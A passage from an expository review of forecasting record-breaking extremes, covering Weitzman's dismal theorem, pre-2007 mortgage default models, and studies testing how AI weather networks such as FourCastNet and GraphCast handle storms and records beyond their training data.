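The thicker tail reflects how often new peaks exceed the estimated level, not just a pessimistic choice of prior. If a million towns each recorded ten peaks from normal distributions and marked the level where $t$ equals 4, the next peak would pass the mark in about 1,600 of them, rather than the 32 a normal tail would give. This calculation assumes that peaks are normally distributed, which ten observations cannot establish for the tail.

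### Weitzman's dismal theorem

In *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009), the economist Martin Weitzman combined this thick tail with aversion to risk. He asked how much consumption people should give up today to guarantee one extra unit in the distant future. His "dismal theorem" shows that, under four main premises, this amount has no upper limit.

1. The spread of future outcomes is unknown. Let $C$ be future consumption as a multiple of today's, after climate damage. Its logarithm is $Y=\mu+sZ$, where $Z$ is a random shock with a known distribution and the scale $s$ is uncertain.
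2. People learn about $s$ only from $n$ observations and a prior proportional to $s^{-k}$. A large $k$ makes high values of $s$ very improbable, but never rules them out.
3. An extra unit of consumption is worth more to people the poorer they are. In the simplest version its value is $C^{-\eta}$, with $\eta$ above zero.
4. Nobody can confidently set a lower limit on how far consumption might fall.

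If $\beta$ discounts the future and $f$ is the forecast density of $Y$, the amount is

$$\beta\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}e^{-\eta y}f(y)\,dy$$

If $s$ is known and the shocks are normal, $f$ shrinks faster than $e^{-\eta y}$ grows as $y$ falls, so the integral is finite. If $s$ is unknown, $f$ shrinks only as fast as $|y|^{-(n+k)}$. The exponential eventually outgrows any power of $|y|$, so the integral is infinite for every finite $n$.

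As consumption falls, the product inside the integral eventually grows without limit, but the growth may start only when consumption is very low. With $\eta=2$ and $n+k=10$, the product shrinks until consumption is about 0.7% of its central value, and then starts to grow. With $n+k=100$, it shrinks until consumption is about $2\times10^{-22}$ of its central value, which is two millionths of a cent in an economy of 100 trillion dollars.

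Weitzman therefore puts a floor under consumption, based on how much people would pay to avoid a small risk of death. With $\eta=2$, the floor is about 1% of today's consumption if they value a life at 100 times a year's consumption, and 0.1% if they value it at 1,000 times. By the theorem, for any fixed $n$ and $k$, the amount people should give up grows without limit as the value placed on survival does. But for any fixed floor, that amount approaches its true value as data accumulate.

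Nordhaus (2010), in *Economic Policy in the Face of Severe Tail Events*, first disputes the premise about utility, that zero consumption is infinitely bad. It implies that society should pay 10 trillion dollars to deflect an asteroid even if its chance of hitting the Earth were $10^{-1{,}000{,}000}$. Societies tolerate tiny risks when removing them would be ruinously expensive, so he suggests treating near-zero consumption as extremely but not infinitely bad.

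He also shows that a fat tail alone does not make expected utility infinite. Suppose the density of consumption $c$ near zero is proportional to $c^k$, a power law, and utility is proportional to $-c^{1-\alpha}$. Expected utility is then finite whenever $\alpha$ is below $k+2$. For example, it is finite for $\alpha=2.5$ and $k=1.5$, but not for $\alpha=3.5$ and $k=1$. Weitzman gets an infinite value for any degree of risk aversion because he applies the power law to the logarithm of consumption, which makes near-total collapse far more probable.

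The result also depends on the prior. Nordhaus cites John Geweke, who found that small changes in prior information can switch expected utility between finite and infinite. Weitzman acknowledges that a prior falling to zero faster than any power of $1/s$ removes the infinity. He replies that the answer, though finite, is possibly huge and depends on the details of that prior, and that any other method of making it finite has the same problem.

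Nordhaus argues that evidence can supply some of the missing limits. He says data on ancient climates put a secure but high upper bound on how strongly temperature responds to greenhouse gases, and the distribution of past collapses in consumption does not have a fat enough tail to trigger the theorem. But the record of past collapses is also finite, so it is informative about an unprecedented collapse only if the same process would produce it. Nordhaus's objection that the theorem leaves out policies is harder to answer. If no policy can prevent the worst outcomes, they should not affect the choice between policies.

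The infinity is therefore the weakest part of the argument. Weitzman (2011) wrote that he was far more committed to the basic ideas than to the particular mathematics. The practical concern doesn't depend on an infinite result. Quiggin (2017) finds that outcomes in the upper tail of climate sensitivity account for most of the social cost of carbon dioxide, even without fat tails, unlimited losses or events with a probability of 1% or less.

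### House prices and mortgage defaults

American mortgage lending before 2007 offers a case in which forecasters underestimated a disaster that then happened. Lenders and investors used statistical models, fitted to past loans, to predict defaults. Their forecasts had two components:

$$P(\text{default})=\sum_h P(h)\,P(\text{default}\mid h)$$

where $h$ stands for a path that house prices might take. Like the pessimistic analysis of the flood barriers, a national fall in prices would affect many loans at once. Suppose a pool of mortgages would lose 5% of its value if prices rose and 20% if they fell. If a fall has a 5% chance, the expected loss is 5.75%. If it has a 30% chance, the expected loss is 9.5%, and an investor protected against losses up to 10% is six times as likely to lose money.

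Gerardi, Lehnert and colleagues (2009), in *Making sense of the subprime crisis*, examined whether market participants misjudged the probability of a large fall in house prices or its effect on foreclosures. They conclude that the available data should have shown market participants that such a fall would cause many more foreclosures. Analysts' reports from the time suggest that most analysts understood this but thought such a fall unlikely. The blog post *Conditional Insight, Unconditional Disaster* notes, for instance, that Lehman Brothers published forecasts under different assumptions in 2005.

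The conditional forecasts also had errors. Gerardi and colleagues found that models of individual loans would have predicted a smaller rise in foreclosures than occurred. Such models can miss defaults because they count a refinanced loan as repaid, even if the same owner later defaults on the new one. Models that followed owners instead of loans did not have this problem.

The analysts had little evidence for any particular low probability of a fall in prices, while the losses depended heavily on that figure. This criticism is more defensible than blaming them only because prices fell, which would judge forecasts by selected outcomes. It is hard to tell from one fall how wrong the low probability was, because an event with a 5% chance sometimes happens.

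Rajan, Seru and Vig (2015), in *The failure of models that predict failure*, identify a different error, in the conditional component. Lenders increasingly sold their loans to investors, who saw only reported characteristics such as credit scores, so lenders had less reason to check unreported ones, such as whether a borrower's job was secure. Using data on securitised subprime loans (loans to riskier borrowers, pooled and sold to investors) issued from 1997 to 2006, Rajan and colleagues found that interest rates came to depend only on the reported characteristics. A borrower in 2006 could therefore be riskier than one with the same credit score in 2000, and a model fitted to the older loans would underestimate the risk of the newer ones.

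The two explanations are hard to separate. In an earlier version of their study, Gerardi and colleagues (2008) report that the average loan made in 2006 defaulted more often than loans in the riskiest category of 2004. Either falling prices or worse borrowers within each category could explain this, but a shift toward riskier reported categories could not. The evidence on interest rates suggests that lenders' behaviour changed, but it does not show that this change caused most of the defaults. The analysts' own reports indicate that the probability of a price fall mattered a great deal.

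Both explanations can be true, but they call for different data. Records from other countries or earlier decades in which house prices fell would have helped forecasters judge the chance of a fall and its consequences, but someone would have had to look at the new loans to find out what lenders had stopped checking.

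## Experiments that remove strong storms from the training data

The mortgage models failed after lending practices and house prices had both changed, so it is hard to tell how much missing data contributed. Researchers can change a weather network's training data and keep everything else the same. In their 2025 study of gray swan cyclones, Sun and colleagues trained copies of one network with and without strong tropical storms in the training data, then compared the copies' forecasts of the strongest storms of recent years.

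### ERA5, the record behind most AI weather models

Most AI weather models train on ERA5, a reanalysis that gives wind, pressure, temperature and humidity on a global grid with points a quarter of a degree apart, or about 28 km at the equator. Observations since 1979 don't cover the whole atmosphere every hour. To fill the gaps, ECMWF ran a physics-based weather model through the past and kept adjusting it toward the observations from each date, such as readings from weather stations, balloons and satellites. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* notes that the networks' starting conditions and evaluations also generally depend on physics-based models.

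A grid this coarse smooths out extremes. For the storm that brought 144 mm of rain to Dubai Airport, ERA5 has a peak of 60 mm in 12 hours, averaged over a square 100 km wide around the city. The two figures differ partly because they cover different areas and periods, but ERA5 is also known to miss some of the highest rainfall totals.

ERA5 also makes tropical cyclones too weak. Meteorologists rank these storms from Category 1 to Category 5 by wind speed, and stronger storms have lower central pressure. Five to seven real storms a year reach Category 5. Sun and colleagues defined Category 5 in ERA5 as a central pressure below 970 hPa for at least 12 hours, and only 20 storms met that definition between 2018 and 2023. One of the 20 was not a real storm and resulted from an error in the physics-based model behind ERA5, according to *Supporting Information* (Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues,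 2025). The experiment therefore measures how well a network forecasts storms as ERA5 represents them.

### Five versions of the past

Sun and colleagues chose FourCastNet because its code was public and it needed much less computation to train than newer networks. It forecasts 20 atmospheric variables six hours ahead, and each output becomes the next input, so a five-day forecast takes 20 steps. *FourCastNet* (2022) reported that the model could forecast a hurricane's growth from a tropical depression to landfall in Florida, but called for a quantitative study of such forecasts.

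The full training set contains about 54,000 snapshots of the globe, one every six hours from 1979 to 2015. The researchers made four smaller sets from it. The main one leaves out every snapshot with a sea-level pressure below 988 hPa anywhere within 30 degrees of the equator. These are roughly the snapshots that contain a storm of Category 3 or above.

| Version | Snapshots removed | Approximate share removed |
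|---|---|---|
| Full | None | 0% |
| No strong storms | Below 988 hPa anywhere in the tropics | 25% |
| Random removal | Chosen at random from those without strong storms | 25% |
| No Pacific storms | Below 988 hPa in the tropical Western Pacific | 13% |
| No Atlantic storms | Below 988 hPa in the tropical North Atlantic | 2% |

The random-removal set is the control. A network trained without strong storms might do badly just because it had a quarter less data, or because most of the removed snapshots came from the cyclone season. The control has the same size and distribution over the year as the set without strong storms, but keeps every strong storm.

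Because chance also affects training, Sun and colleagues trained five networks on each set from different random starting values, 25 in all. Each network took about a week to train on four graphics processors.

They tested the networks on the 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, which none of the training sets included. Each network forecast each storm from 51 slightly different estimates of the starting conditions, so the five networks of each version made 20 × 51 × 5 = 5,100 forecasts. They ran the test twice, once starting from each storm's weak phase, a day before its pressure fell below 988 hPa, and once from its strong phase, a day after.

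### Forecasts of the strongest storms

Hurricane Lee formed over the Atlantic in September 2023, and its winds increased by 85 miles per hour in a single day. In ERA5, its pressure fell to about 960 hPa. The networks trained on the full set and the control set forecast this intensification fairly well, though about a day late, and almost all of their forecasts had the pressure falling below 970 hPa. In every forecast from the networks trained without strong storms, Lee weakened at first and then slowly strengthened, and its pressure was still above 980 hPa after five days.

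Sun and colleagues describe the storm in the failed forecast as a moderate Category 3. In a later article for *SIAM News*, Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues place it in the Category 2 range. Someone reading the forecasts would have had no warning that they were wrong, because none of them predicted a Category 5 storm, across five separately trained networks and 51 sets of starting conditions.

The other storms followed the same pattern. Starting from the weak phase, the networks trained without strong storms had some skill for a day, but then their storms almost stopped strengthening near 988 hPa and barely fell below 980. Starting from the strong phase, when the storm was already stronger than any tropical cyclone in their training data, they forecast that it would weaken. A few individual forecasts reached 970 hPa, but only because the calculation had become unstable and was about to break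 down. The full and control networks also made the storms somewhat too weak, but by much less.

Removing strong storms from the training data had little effect on the usual measures of skill. In forecasts that Sun and colleagues started on the 1st and 15th of each month in 2018, all three versions had similar average errors for winds and the height of pressure surfaces, both globally and in the tropics. They also did about equally well on Category 1 and 2 storms, and on the tracks of the Category 5 storms, which depend mostly on the large-scale winds around them. A developer therefore could not have used average scores to tell which networks could forecast a Category 5 storm.

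The random-removal control strongly supports the causal conclusion for this network. Both reduced sets had the same size and seasonal pattern, so the difference in results must come from which snapshots the researchers removed. It is less clear how closely the removal resembles a natural gap in the record.

First, the experiment compares two very different training sets. The full set has about 2,700 snapshots with storms below 970 hPa, and the reduced set has none below 988 hPa. With only these two cases, the experiment doesn't show how many such examples a network needs. A real gray swan might also be only slightly stronger than the strongest storms in a record that already includes many violent ones.

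Second, the cut biased the remaining data on storms near the limit. For technical reasons, Sun and colleagues also had to remove the two snapshots before each strong one. A snapshot of a storm at 990 hPa therefore stayed in the training set only if the storm's pressure didn't fall below 988 hPa in the next 12 hours. In the training data, storms near the limit never crossed it in that time, and in the networks' forecasts, storms stop strengthening at about the same limit. A record that lacks strong storms by chance has the same bias, but probably a weaker one, because fewer storms come close to its limit. The networks may therefore have failed partly because they correctly learned a pattern that the cut created, and the experiment may overstate how badly a network would forecast a storm slightly stronger than any in a natural record.

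### Strong storms in another ocean

The networks trained without strong storms in one ocean basin did much better. Sun and colleagues tested each network on storms from the basin whose strong storms had been removed from its training data, with 13 test storms in the Western Pacific and four in the North Atlantic. Each network forecast that all of its test storms would intensify, from either starting phase, and many of the forecast pressures fell well below 970 hPa. For three of the 13 Pacific storms, the network trained without strong Pacific storms did about as well as the one trained on the full data.

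Overall, these networks did worse than the full networks, possibly because they had fewer strong storms to learn from, but four Atlantic storms are too few to measure precisely how much worse they did. The transfer is still surprising, because the inputs contain indirect information about location, so a network could have learned that deep storms happen only in the other ocean. The Pacific data had the same selection near 988 hPa as the main reduced set, yet examples from elsewhere were enough to overcome it.

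Strong storms outside the tropics did not help in this way. The main reduced set still contained many mid-latitude storms with pressures below 988 hPa, some as low as those of a Category 5 cyclone. Sun and colleagues attribute this to physical differences between the two kinds of storm. A tropical cyclone draws its energy from heat released as water vapour condenses, and its strongest winds blow near the centre. Mid-latitude storms grow from the contrast between warm and cold air, and their winds have a different pattern. In the tropics, wind speed rises clearly as pressure drops below 1,000 hPa, whereas in the middle latitudes very low pressure often comes with light winds.

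A pressure of 960 hPa was therefore familiar to the network, but not in combination with a tropical cyclone's winds and humidity. The researchers inferred this from the distributions of pressure and wind and did not test it separately, but the transfer between oceans fits the explanation. FourCastNet could not learn to forecast strong tropical cyclones from mild ones, which had the right physics but were too weak, or from mid-latitude storms, which had low pressure but different physics.

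### Whether the networks learned the physics

A network that had learned the laws governing cyclones might be able to apply them to stronger ones. Sun and colleagues tested this with a law called gradient-wind balance. Above the lowest layer of the atmosphere, the inward push of pressure on the air circling a cyclone roughly balances the outward effects of its rotation:

$$g\,\frac{\partial Z}{\partial r}=\frac{V^2}{r}+fV$$

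Here $Z$ is the height of a surface of constant pressure, $r$ the distance from the storm's centre, $V$ the wind speed, $g$ the acceleration due to gravity and $f$ a number that represents the Earth's rotation at the storm's latitude. Suppose air circles at 50 metres per second, 50 km from the centre of a storm at 20 degrees north. The right-hand side is then about 0.05 + 0.0025 metres per second squared, so the pressure surface should rise by about 5.4 m for each kilometre away from the centre.

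The Category 5 storms in ERA5 satisfy this balance at all distances from the centre, but FourCastNet's forecasts violate it within about 200 km. The forecast pressure field implies winds of about the right strength, but the strongest of them are too far from the centre.

The full networks violated the law about as badly as those trained without strong storms, but they forecast the storms' strength much better. The violations therefore can't explain the difference in forecasts, which Sun and colleagues conclude is mainly due to the missing examples. The violations do suggest that even the full networks relied on patterns in the data that don't fully capture the law. Developers could penalize violations during training, but the researchers doubt that this alone would produce good forecasts of unseen storms.

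### Dubai's record rain

The transfer between oceans is a form of translocation, which would also explain the AI forecasts of Dubai's rainfall in April 2024. The largest 12-hour total in the training data for that area was 33 mm, a little over half of what fell in this storm. Sun and colleagues compared forecasts from the networks GraphCast, FuXi and ECMWF's AIFS.

| Source | Days ahead | Peak 12-hour rainfall |
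|---|---|---|
| ERA5 | – | 60 mm |
| GraphCast | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| GraphCast | 8 | Over 40 mm |
| AIFS | 5 | Over 50 mm |
| FuXi | 5 | About 25 mm |
| FuXi | 1 | 44 mm |

The combination of humidity and strong southerly wind near Dubai was unprecedented, although neither was by itself. Together they carried more moisture northward than on any day in the local record. The training data contained many mid-latitude storms from elsewhere in the Northern Hemisphere with similar circulation and at least as much rain.

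To test whether GraphCast had learned from those storms, the researchers trained it further on altered data from 2008 to 2017. They capped the rain in similar storms outside the Dubai area at 15 mm per six hours, or 30 mm per 12 hours. Khaberni reports in the Arabic news article *قبل وقوعها بـ8 أيام.. الذكاء الاصطناعي توقع أمطار دبي الاستثنائية* that the researchers left Dubai's own data unchanged. After this training, it reports, the model's forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, although the model still predicted the movement of the weather system correctly. Khaberni also reports that *Science Advances* published the study on 7 October 2026.

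This is good evidence that what GraphCast learns about rain in one region affects its forecasts in another. Unlike in the cyclone experiment, however, the researchers replaced true examples with false ones. A network trained on storms that never bring more than 30 mm should forecast about 30 mm, and this one did. The experiment doesn't show what it would have forecast if those storms had been absent. Sun and colleagues acknowledge that an unambiguous test would require training GraphCast from scratch without them, which they considered too expensive.

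They also calculated which parts of the globe influence the forecast of Dubai's rain over a single six-hour step. In GraphCast, the influence came mostly from nearby areas but extended around the world, and in AIFS it came from a wide band of latitude. This evidence is weaker because it shows which places affect a given forecast, whereas the claim is about which past storms shaped the network's parameters.

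### Failures with the data present

The Dubai study also contains some of the best evidence that missing data is not the only problem. It examined the five wettest comparable storms from 2020 to 2023, which brought about 90 to 100 mm of rain in 12 hours. GraphCast's training data included similar storms with up to 126 mm, but its five-day forecasts of the five storms peaked at only 30 to 60 mm.

Part of this shortfall comes from choosing storms by their outcome, which makes even an ideal forecast of the average look too low. But GraphCast also produced too few very high totals across all its forecasts for April 2024, a comparison that doesn't select storms by outcome.

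Sun and colleagues attribute much of the remaining shortfall to spectral bias, the tendency of neural networks to learn broad patterns more easily than small, sharp ones. Training on squared error makes this worse. If a network forecasts a narrow band of heavy rain 50 km from where it falls, squared error penalizes it twice, once for the rain it wrongly predicted and once for the rain it missed. Forecasting a smooth, weak area of rain carries less risk of a large error. Squared error also encourages smoothing when small details are hard to predict days ahead, which is the conditional-mean problem again.

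FuXi forecast a peak of 44 mm for Dubai one day ahead, but only about 25 mm five days ahead. Both forecasts were for the same unprecedented rain and relied on the same training data, so rarity can't explain the difference. FuXi's rainfall fields lose fine detail as the forecast gets longer, and this smoothing can explain it.

The same smoothing probably explains some of the error that the FourCastNet networks trained on the full dataset made on Category 5 storms. It can't explain why removing strong storms made the forecasts so much worse, since all the versions shared the same design and training method.

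### Other networks and other hazards

The University of Chicago, where several of the researchers work, has promoted the two studies with articles that seem to contradict each other. In May 2025, UChicago News' *AI is good at weather forecasting. Can it predict freak weather events?* reported that neural networks cannot forecast events beyond the scope of their training data. In October 2026, the Institute for Climate and Sustainable Growth published *AI Weather Models Can Predict Unprecedented Extreme Events*. The first article generalises from one network and one kind of storm, while the second's headline refers to events that are unprecedented in one region but have counterparts elsewhere.

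Sun and colleagues expect other AI weather models to share FourCastNet's limitation because they learn in much the same way, by predicting the next state of the atmosphere from the current one. This is plausible but untested. FourCastNet may extrapolate particularly poorly, since its design, AFNO, was one of the two that lost almost the entire signal in the Oroville Dam test described in *Harnessing AI data-driven global weather models for climate attribution*. FourCastNet also gives a single outcome for each set of starting conditions, and a network trained to forecast a whole distribution might behave differently, as the results in *Beyond the record* suggest.

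A successful forecast of a single event can't show whether a model extrapolates beyond its training data. *An update to ECMWF's machine-learned weather forecast model AIFS* (2025) reports that AIFS predicted the record snowfall on the American Gulf Coast in January 2025 ten days ahead, and presents the storm as far outside the training data. The snowfall was a record for the Gulf Coast, but snow is common in many other places. To tell whether AIFS extrapolated or transferred what it had learned from snowstorms elsewhere, researchers would need to train a version without similar storms.

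No one seems to have repeated the full experiment on another global weather model. The closest test used StormGen, a network that generates rainstorms for southeast Texas. Tsao, Chaney and colleagues (2026), in *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records*, withheld from its training data the 96 storm windows with the most extreme combinations of duration and peak rainfall, including Hurricane Harvey. StormGen then generated 32 continuations of each withheld storm from its opening rainfall. For a typical storm, 34% of the continuations came within a factor of 1.25 of both the true duration and the true peak. This share varied from storm to storm but did not fall steadily with storm severity.

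This result suggests that some networks can produce storms more extreme than those they trained on. But Tsao and colleagues told StormGen to generate an extreme storm, though they didn't give it the true duration or intensity. FourCastNet had to predict from the weather alone that a storm would become extreme, and it failed. StormGen shows that a network can sometimes describe an unseen storm when instructed to, which is useful for testing flood defences but not for warning people that a storm is coming.

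Sun and colleagues think a network might learn to forecast some other extremes from milder examples, even though this failed for Category 5 cyclones. Heatwaves and cold spells, for instance, both involve winds that carry air from warmer or colder regions, so examples of one might help a network forecast the other. The researchers have published their code, the 25 trained networks and the dates they removed, so another group could train a probabilistic network on the same reduced record.

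## Single-value AI forecasts of record-breaking weather

AI weather models already in use have unintended gaps in their training data. Researchers can look for the effects of these gaps by testing the models on record-breaking weather. Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) tested GraphCast, Pangu-Weather and FuXi this way in *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*. Each of these models issues one value for each place and time. The researchers compared them with HRES, the high-resolution single forecast from ECMWF's physics-based model.

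### A year of broken records

Zhang and colleagues defined a record separately for each place and calendar month. They took the highest and lowest temperature and the highest wind speed from 1979 to 2017 at every land point outside Antarctica on ERA5's quarter-degree grid. Any later value beyond those limits counted as a record, so a warm January day could be a record even if the same temperature would be ordinary in April. In 2020 they found 162,751 heat records, 32,991 cold records and 53,345 wind records. These records are far from independent, because one heatwave can break records at many neighbouring points.

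They measured accuracy by root mean square error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared error. Over all of 2020, GraphCast and FuXi forecast temperature better than HRES at most lead times, and all three AI models forecast wind better at nearly all of them. For record-breaking events alone, HRES forecast heat, cold and wind better at almost every lead time. Its advantage was largest in the first few days.

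The AI models also forecast too few records, while HRES forecast about the right number. The AI models' errors grew almost in proportion to the margin by which the weather broke a record, mostly because they underestimated the severity of the weather. HRES underestimated record heat and wind only mildly, and its error for cold records hardly changed with the margin.

The AI models behaved as if they had a soft cap near the most extreme value in the local training data. Zhang and colleagues conclude that the models have a "structural extrapolation problem". They argue that AI models essentially interpolate between past weather patterns, whereas physical equations have no special limit at a historical record. The pattern was the same in 2018, and it persisted when the researchers kept only the largest record per month at each point.

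### An average against one possible outcome

The rival explanation is that the two kinds of forecast represent different things. A network trained on squared error learns to predict the conditional mean, whereas HRES simulates one possible outcome. Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models on record breaking heat*, argue that comparing the two mistakes a difference in forecast type for a difference in quality.

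Selecting days by their outcome makes even a perfect average look too low. Suppose the outcome follows a normal distribution and the forecaster correctly reports its mean. Write $Z$ for the number of standard deviations by which the outcome exceeds that mean. The average of $Z$ on days when it exceeds $k$ is

$$\mathbb{E}[Z\mid Z>k]=\frac{\phi(k)}{1-\Phi(k)}$$

where $\phi$ is the density of the standard normal distribution and $\Phi(k)$ is its probability of a value up to $k$.

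| Days selected | Share of days | Average outcome above the forecast |
|---|---|---|
| More than 1 standard deviation above | 16% | 1.5 standard deviations |
| More than 2 above | 2.3% | 2.4 |
| More than 3 above | 0.13% | 3.3 |

If the forecast is 30°C and temperatures are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 2°C, the days above 34°C average 34.7°C and the days above 36°C average 36.6°C. The forecaster seems to underestimate the heat by 4.7°C on the first set of days and by 6.6°C on the second, although the forecast is perfect and has no cap. Van Velthoven and colleagues prove in *Beyond the record* that, for other distributions too, raising the threshold never reduces the shortfall if the forecaster's information stays the same.

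Selection alone doesn't explain why HRES did better on the same days, since it affects HRES as well. The difference can come from damping. Imagine measuring temperature in standard deviations from normal. A physics-based run varies as much as the real weather and has a correlation of 0.9 with it. A network with exactly the same information, trained on squared error, would learn to report 0.9 times the run's value. If everything is normally distributed, the two compare as follows:

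| | Physics-based run | Damped forecast |
|---|---|---|
| RMSE on all days | 0.45 | 0.44 |
| Average forecast when the outcome is 3 | 2.70 | 2.43 |
| RMSE when the outcome is 3 | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| How often the forecast exceeds 3 | 1 day in 740 | 1 day in 2,300 |

The damped forecast is better overall but worse on extremes. It predicts too few extremes, and its shortfall grows in proportion to the outcome. The example reproduces the pattern that Zhang and colleagues found, even though it has no missing training data and both forecasts contain the same information.

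Wessel and colleagues found a similar deficit in a forecast that uses no training data. On heat records in 2022, the average of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble had a much larger error than HRES, which is from the same family of physics-based models. They attribute this to averaging, but that can't be the whole reason, because HRES was above the ensemble average on more than 80% of the records. A run picked at random from an ideal ensemble would be above it only about half the time, even on record days. HRES also had a finer grid, and the ensemble predicted heat records too rarely. The comparison still shows that a forecast can do poorly on records for reasons other than missing data.

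Damping is a poor explanation for HRES's large lead in the first few days, so there must be another cause. A day ahead, the weather is much more predictable, so the average should be close to the outcome. If the correlation in the example were 0.99 instead of 0.9, the errors on extremes would be nearly the same, at 0.14 and 0.15.

### A test that selects days by their forecasts

Zhang and colleagues anticipated the objection about selecting cases by outcome, so they ran a second test on cases where the forecasts, rather than the observations, exceeded the old record. They compared HRES with the operational version of GraphCast, which starts from the same ECMWF estimate of current weather, and kept only the cases where both models forecast a record. There were far fewer of these, but HRES still had smaller errors.

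This answers the strongest version of the objection. If GraphCast reported the true conditional mean and used all the information HRES had, its expected squared error would be lower than HRES's on any set of days selected using the two models' forecasts. In the damping example, on days when both forecasts exceed 3, the damped forecast has an RMSE of 0.44, compared with 0.57 for the physics-based run. That HRES did better therefore suggests that operational GraphCast did not report the true conditional mean, or that it lacked information HRES had.

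The test doesn't show why. HRES runs on a finer grid, which could help it near mountains and coasts, and a network can estimate the average poorly for many reasons besides a lack of extremes in its training data. The test also leaves out every record that GraphCast failed to forecast, although such misses are a large part of the case against it. A model that could never forecast values beyond the old record would have no cases in the test.

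Zhang and colleagues also compared how well the models identified records. They measured precision, the share of forecast records that occurred, and recall, the share of actual records that the model forecast. They then shifted each model's forecasts up and down by multiples of their local standard deviation to measure the trade-off between the two. HRES had higher precision than GraphCast at the same recall.

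This is better evidence than the errors on observed records, because it counts false alarms and shifting the forecasts undoes much of the damping. At a single location in the damping example, the two forecasts would have identical curves. But in the main comparison, Zhang and colleagues scored the AI models against ERA5 and HRES against ECMWF's own analysis, its estimate of the weather when each forecast starts, and this choice greatly affected the results.

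### When two records of the weather disagree

ECMWF produces the HRES analysis much as it does ERA5, but with a newer version of its physics-based model and a finer grid. Scoring each model against its own reference is common practice, because a model trained on ERA5 learns ERA5's quirks. But the two references can differ widely on records. Using the same limits from ERA5 for both, Zhang and colleagues found more than three times as many cold records and more than six times as many wind records in the HRES analysis as in ERA5 for 2020.

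Van Velthoven and colleagues therefore re-examined the 2020 forecasts with each reference in turn. They used a coarser grid of 1.5 degrees and defined records from 1979 to 2019, so their study is not an exact replication. They varied separately which reference identified the records and which one measured the errors. For forecasts two days ahead, the RMSE on observed records was:

| Records and model | Both from ERA5 | Records from ERA5, errors from HRES analysis | Both from HRES analysis |
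|---|---|---|---|
| Heat (°C), HRES | 2.27 | 0.87 | 1.16 |
| Heat (°C), GraphCast | 1.42 | 1.40 | 1.80 |
| Cold (°C), HRES | 2.51 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Cold (°C), GraphCast | 2.00 | 1.69 | 1.77 |
| Wind (m/s), HRES | 1.35 | 1.16 | 1.01 |
| Wind (m/s), GraphCast | 1.59 | 1.51 | 1.52 |

For temperature, GraphCast had smaller errors than HRES when measured against ERA5, but larger errors when measured against HRES's own analysis. Pangu-Weather and FuXi showed the same reversal on the records from ERA5. The choice of reference also reversed the ranking in ordinary weather, so the problem isn't specific to extremes.

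The middle column helps explain the original result. Zhang and colleagues appear to have used ERA5 to identify the records in their main comparison for every model, but measured HRES's error against its own analysis. On heat records chosen this way, HRES's error was 0.87°C, lower than its 0.96°C over all weather. HRES is unlikely to forecast records better than ordinary days. Only 2,548 of the 7,754 heat records in ERA5 were also records in the HRES analysis, so HRES was often scored on days that were not extreme in that analysis. The AI models were scored against ERA5, the same data used to select the days, so their errors included the full effect of the selection.

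This can't fully explain HRES's advantage, since HRES was also more accurate when Zhang and colleagues used its analysis both to identify records and to measure errors for the operational AI models. Operational GraphCast had been adjusted to that analysis, so this comparison is fairer to it than the table's last column is to the ERA5 version. But the analysis comes from the same physics-based system as HRES, so the two may share errors, especially at short lead times.

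HRES's advantage on wind was more robust. On observed wind records, it had the smallest error under all four combinations of references and at all three lead times tested, from two to ten days. But when Van Velthoven and colleagues kept only cases where both GraphCast and HRES forecast a wind record, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5 (0.90 versus 1.11 metres per second), and the two models' errors were almost equal against the HRES analysis. In the same test for heat, GraphCast had the smaller error against ERA5, and HRES had the smaller error against its own analysis. The results of the second test by Zhang and colleagues, which used a different version of GraphCast, therefore don't generalise to every reference and model.

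The two models also make different mistakes about wind. Against ERA5, 62% of the wind records that GraphCast forecast two days ahead occurred, but it predicted only 22% of all wind records. HRES predicted 43%, but only 25% of its forecast records occurred. Someone who protects a power grid might prefer HRES, whereas someone who needs to avoid false alarms might prefer GraphCast. An error calculated only on observed records doesn't reflect GraphCast's fewer false alarms.

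### The information left after recalibration

A damped forecast can still be useful to someone who knows how to interpret it. If temperatures of 40°C have often followed a model's forecasts of 38°C, a forecaster who sees 38°C should warn of 40°C. Gneiting and colleagues proposed a way to compare models on this basis in *Probabilistic measures afford fair comparisons of AIWP and NWP model output* (2025). They were worried that squared error over all days unfairly favours AI models, because developers train them to minimise it.

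Their method, isotonic distributional regression, turns each single forecast into a probability distribution based on the outcomes that followed similar forecasts. It requires only that a higher forecast never lead to a lower distribution, and it chooses the distributions that meet this condition with the lowest average CRPS. Multiplying every forecast by 0.9 doesn't change their order, so the recalibrated forecasts stay the same, and the two forecasts in the damping example would get identical scores.

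*Towards Fair Comparisons of AI- and Physics-Based Weather Models for Extreme Events* (Biegert, Allen and colleagues, 2026) extended the method to records by scoring the recalibrated forecasts with the threshold-weighted CRPS. It used about 20 million forecast-outcome pairs from 2020 for each variable and lead time. GraphCast scored better than HRES against ERA5 on every kind of record, including pressure and rainfall, at every lead time from one to ten days. The results were broadly consistent against ECMWF's analysis.

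This is strong evidence that damping obscured information that was still present in GraphCast's forecasts. A model with a hard cap at the old record would give the same value for a day that just broke the record and one that broke it by 5°C, and no recalibration could separate them. A soft cap would compress the highest values but keep their order. The method therefore cannot rule out the soft cap that Zhang and colleagues describe, but it shows that much of the information about records survives it.

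The scores show potential more than achievable performance, because Biegert and colleagues fitted the recalibration to the same 2020 outcomes on which they scored it, separately at each grid point. Only about a third of the points had any monthly heat records, with an average of about three each. Those few records could be used in the recalibration to interpret GraphCast's highest forecasts, but forecasters in 2020 did not have them yet.

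Missing data also limits the method in practice, because the recalibrated distribution can contain only outcomes from the data used to fit it. If those data end in 2019, it gives zero probability to any later record. Biegert and colleagues show that every model would then receive the same penalty, equal to the amount by which the weather broke the record. In a trial with Pangu-Weather and HRES, they fitted the method to data from 2018 and 2019 and tested it on 2020. The models' ranking mostly held at the hottest and coldest 1% of historical values, but the gap between potential and actual performance generally widened further into the tail.

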